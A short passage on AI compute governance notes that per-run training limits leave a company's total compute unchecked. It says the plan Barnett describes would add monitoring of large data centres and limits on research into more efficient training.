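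A limit on the size of each training run doesn't limit a company's total compute. The company could still use its chips to run thousands of smaller experiments or AI systems that do research, and both could reduce the compute needed for the next model. The plan Barnett describes would therefore also monitor large data centres and restrict research into more efficient training.
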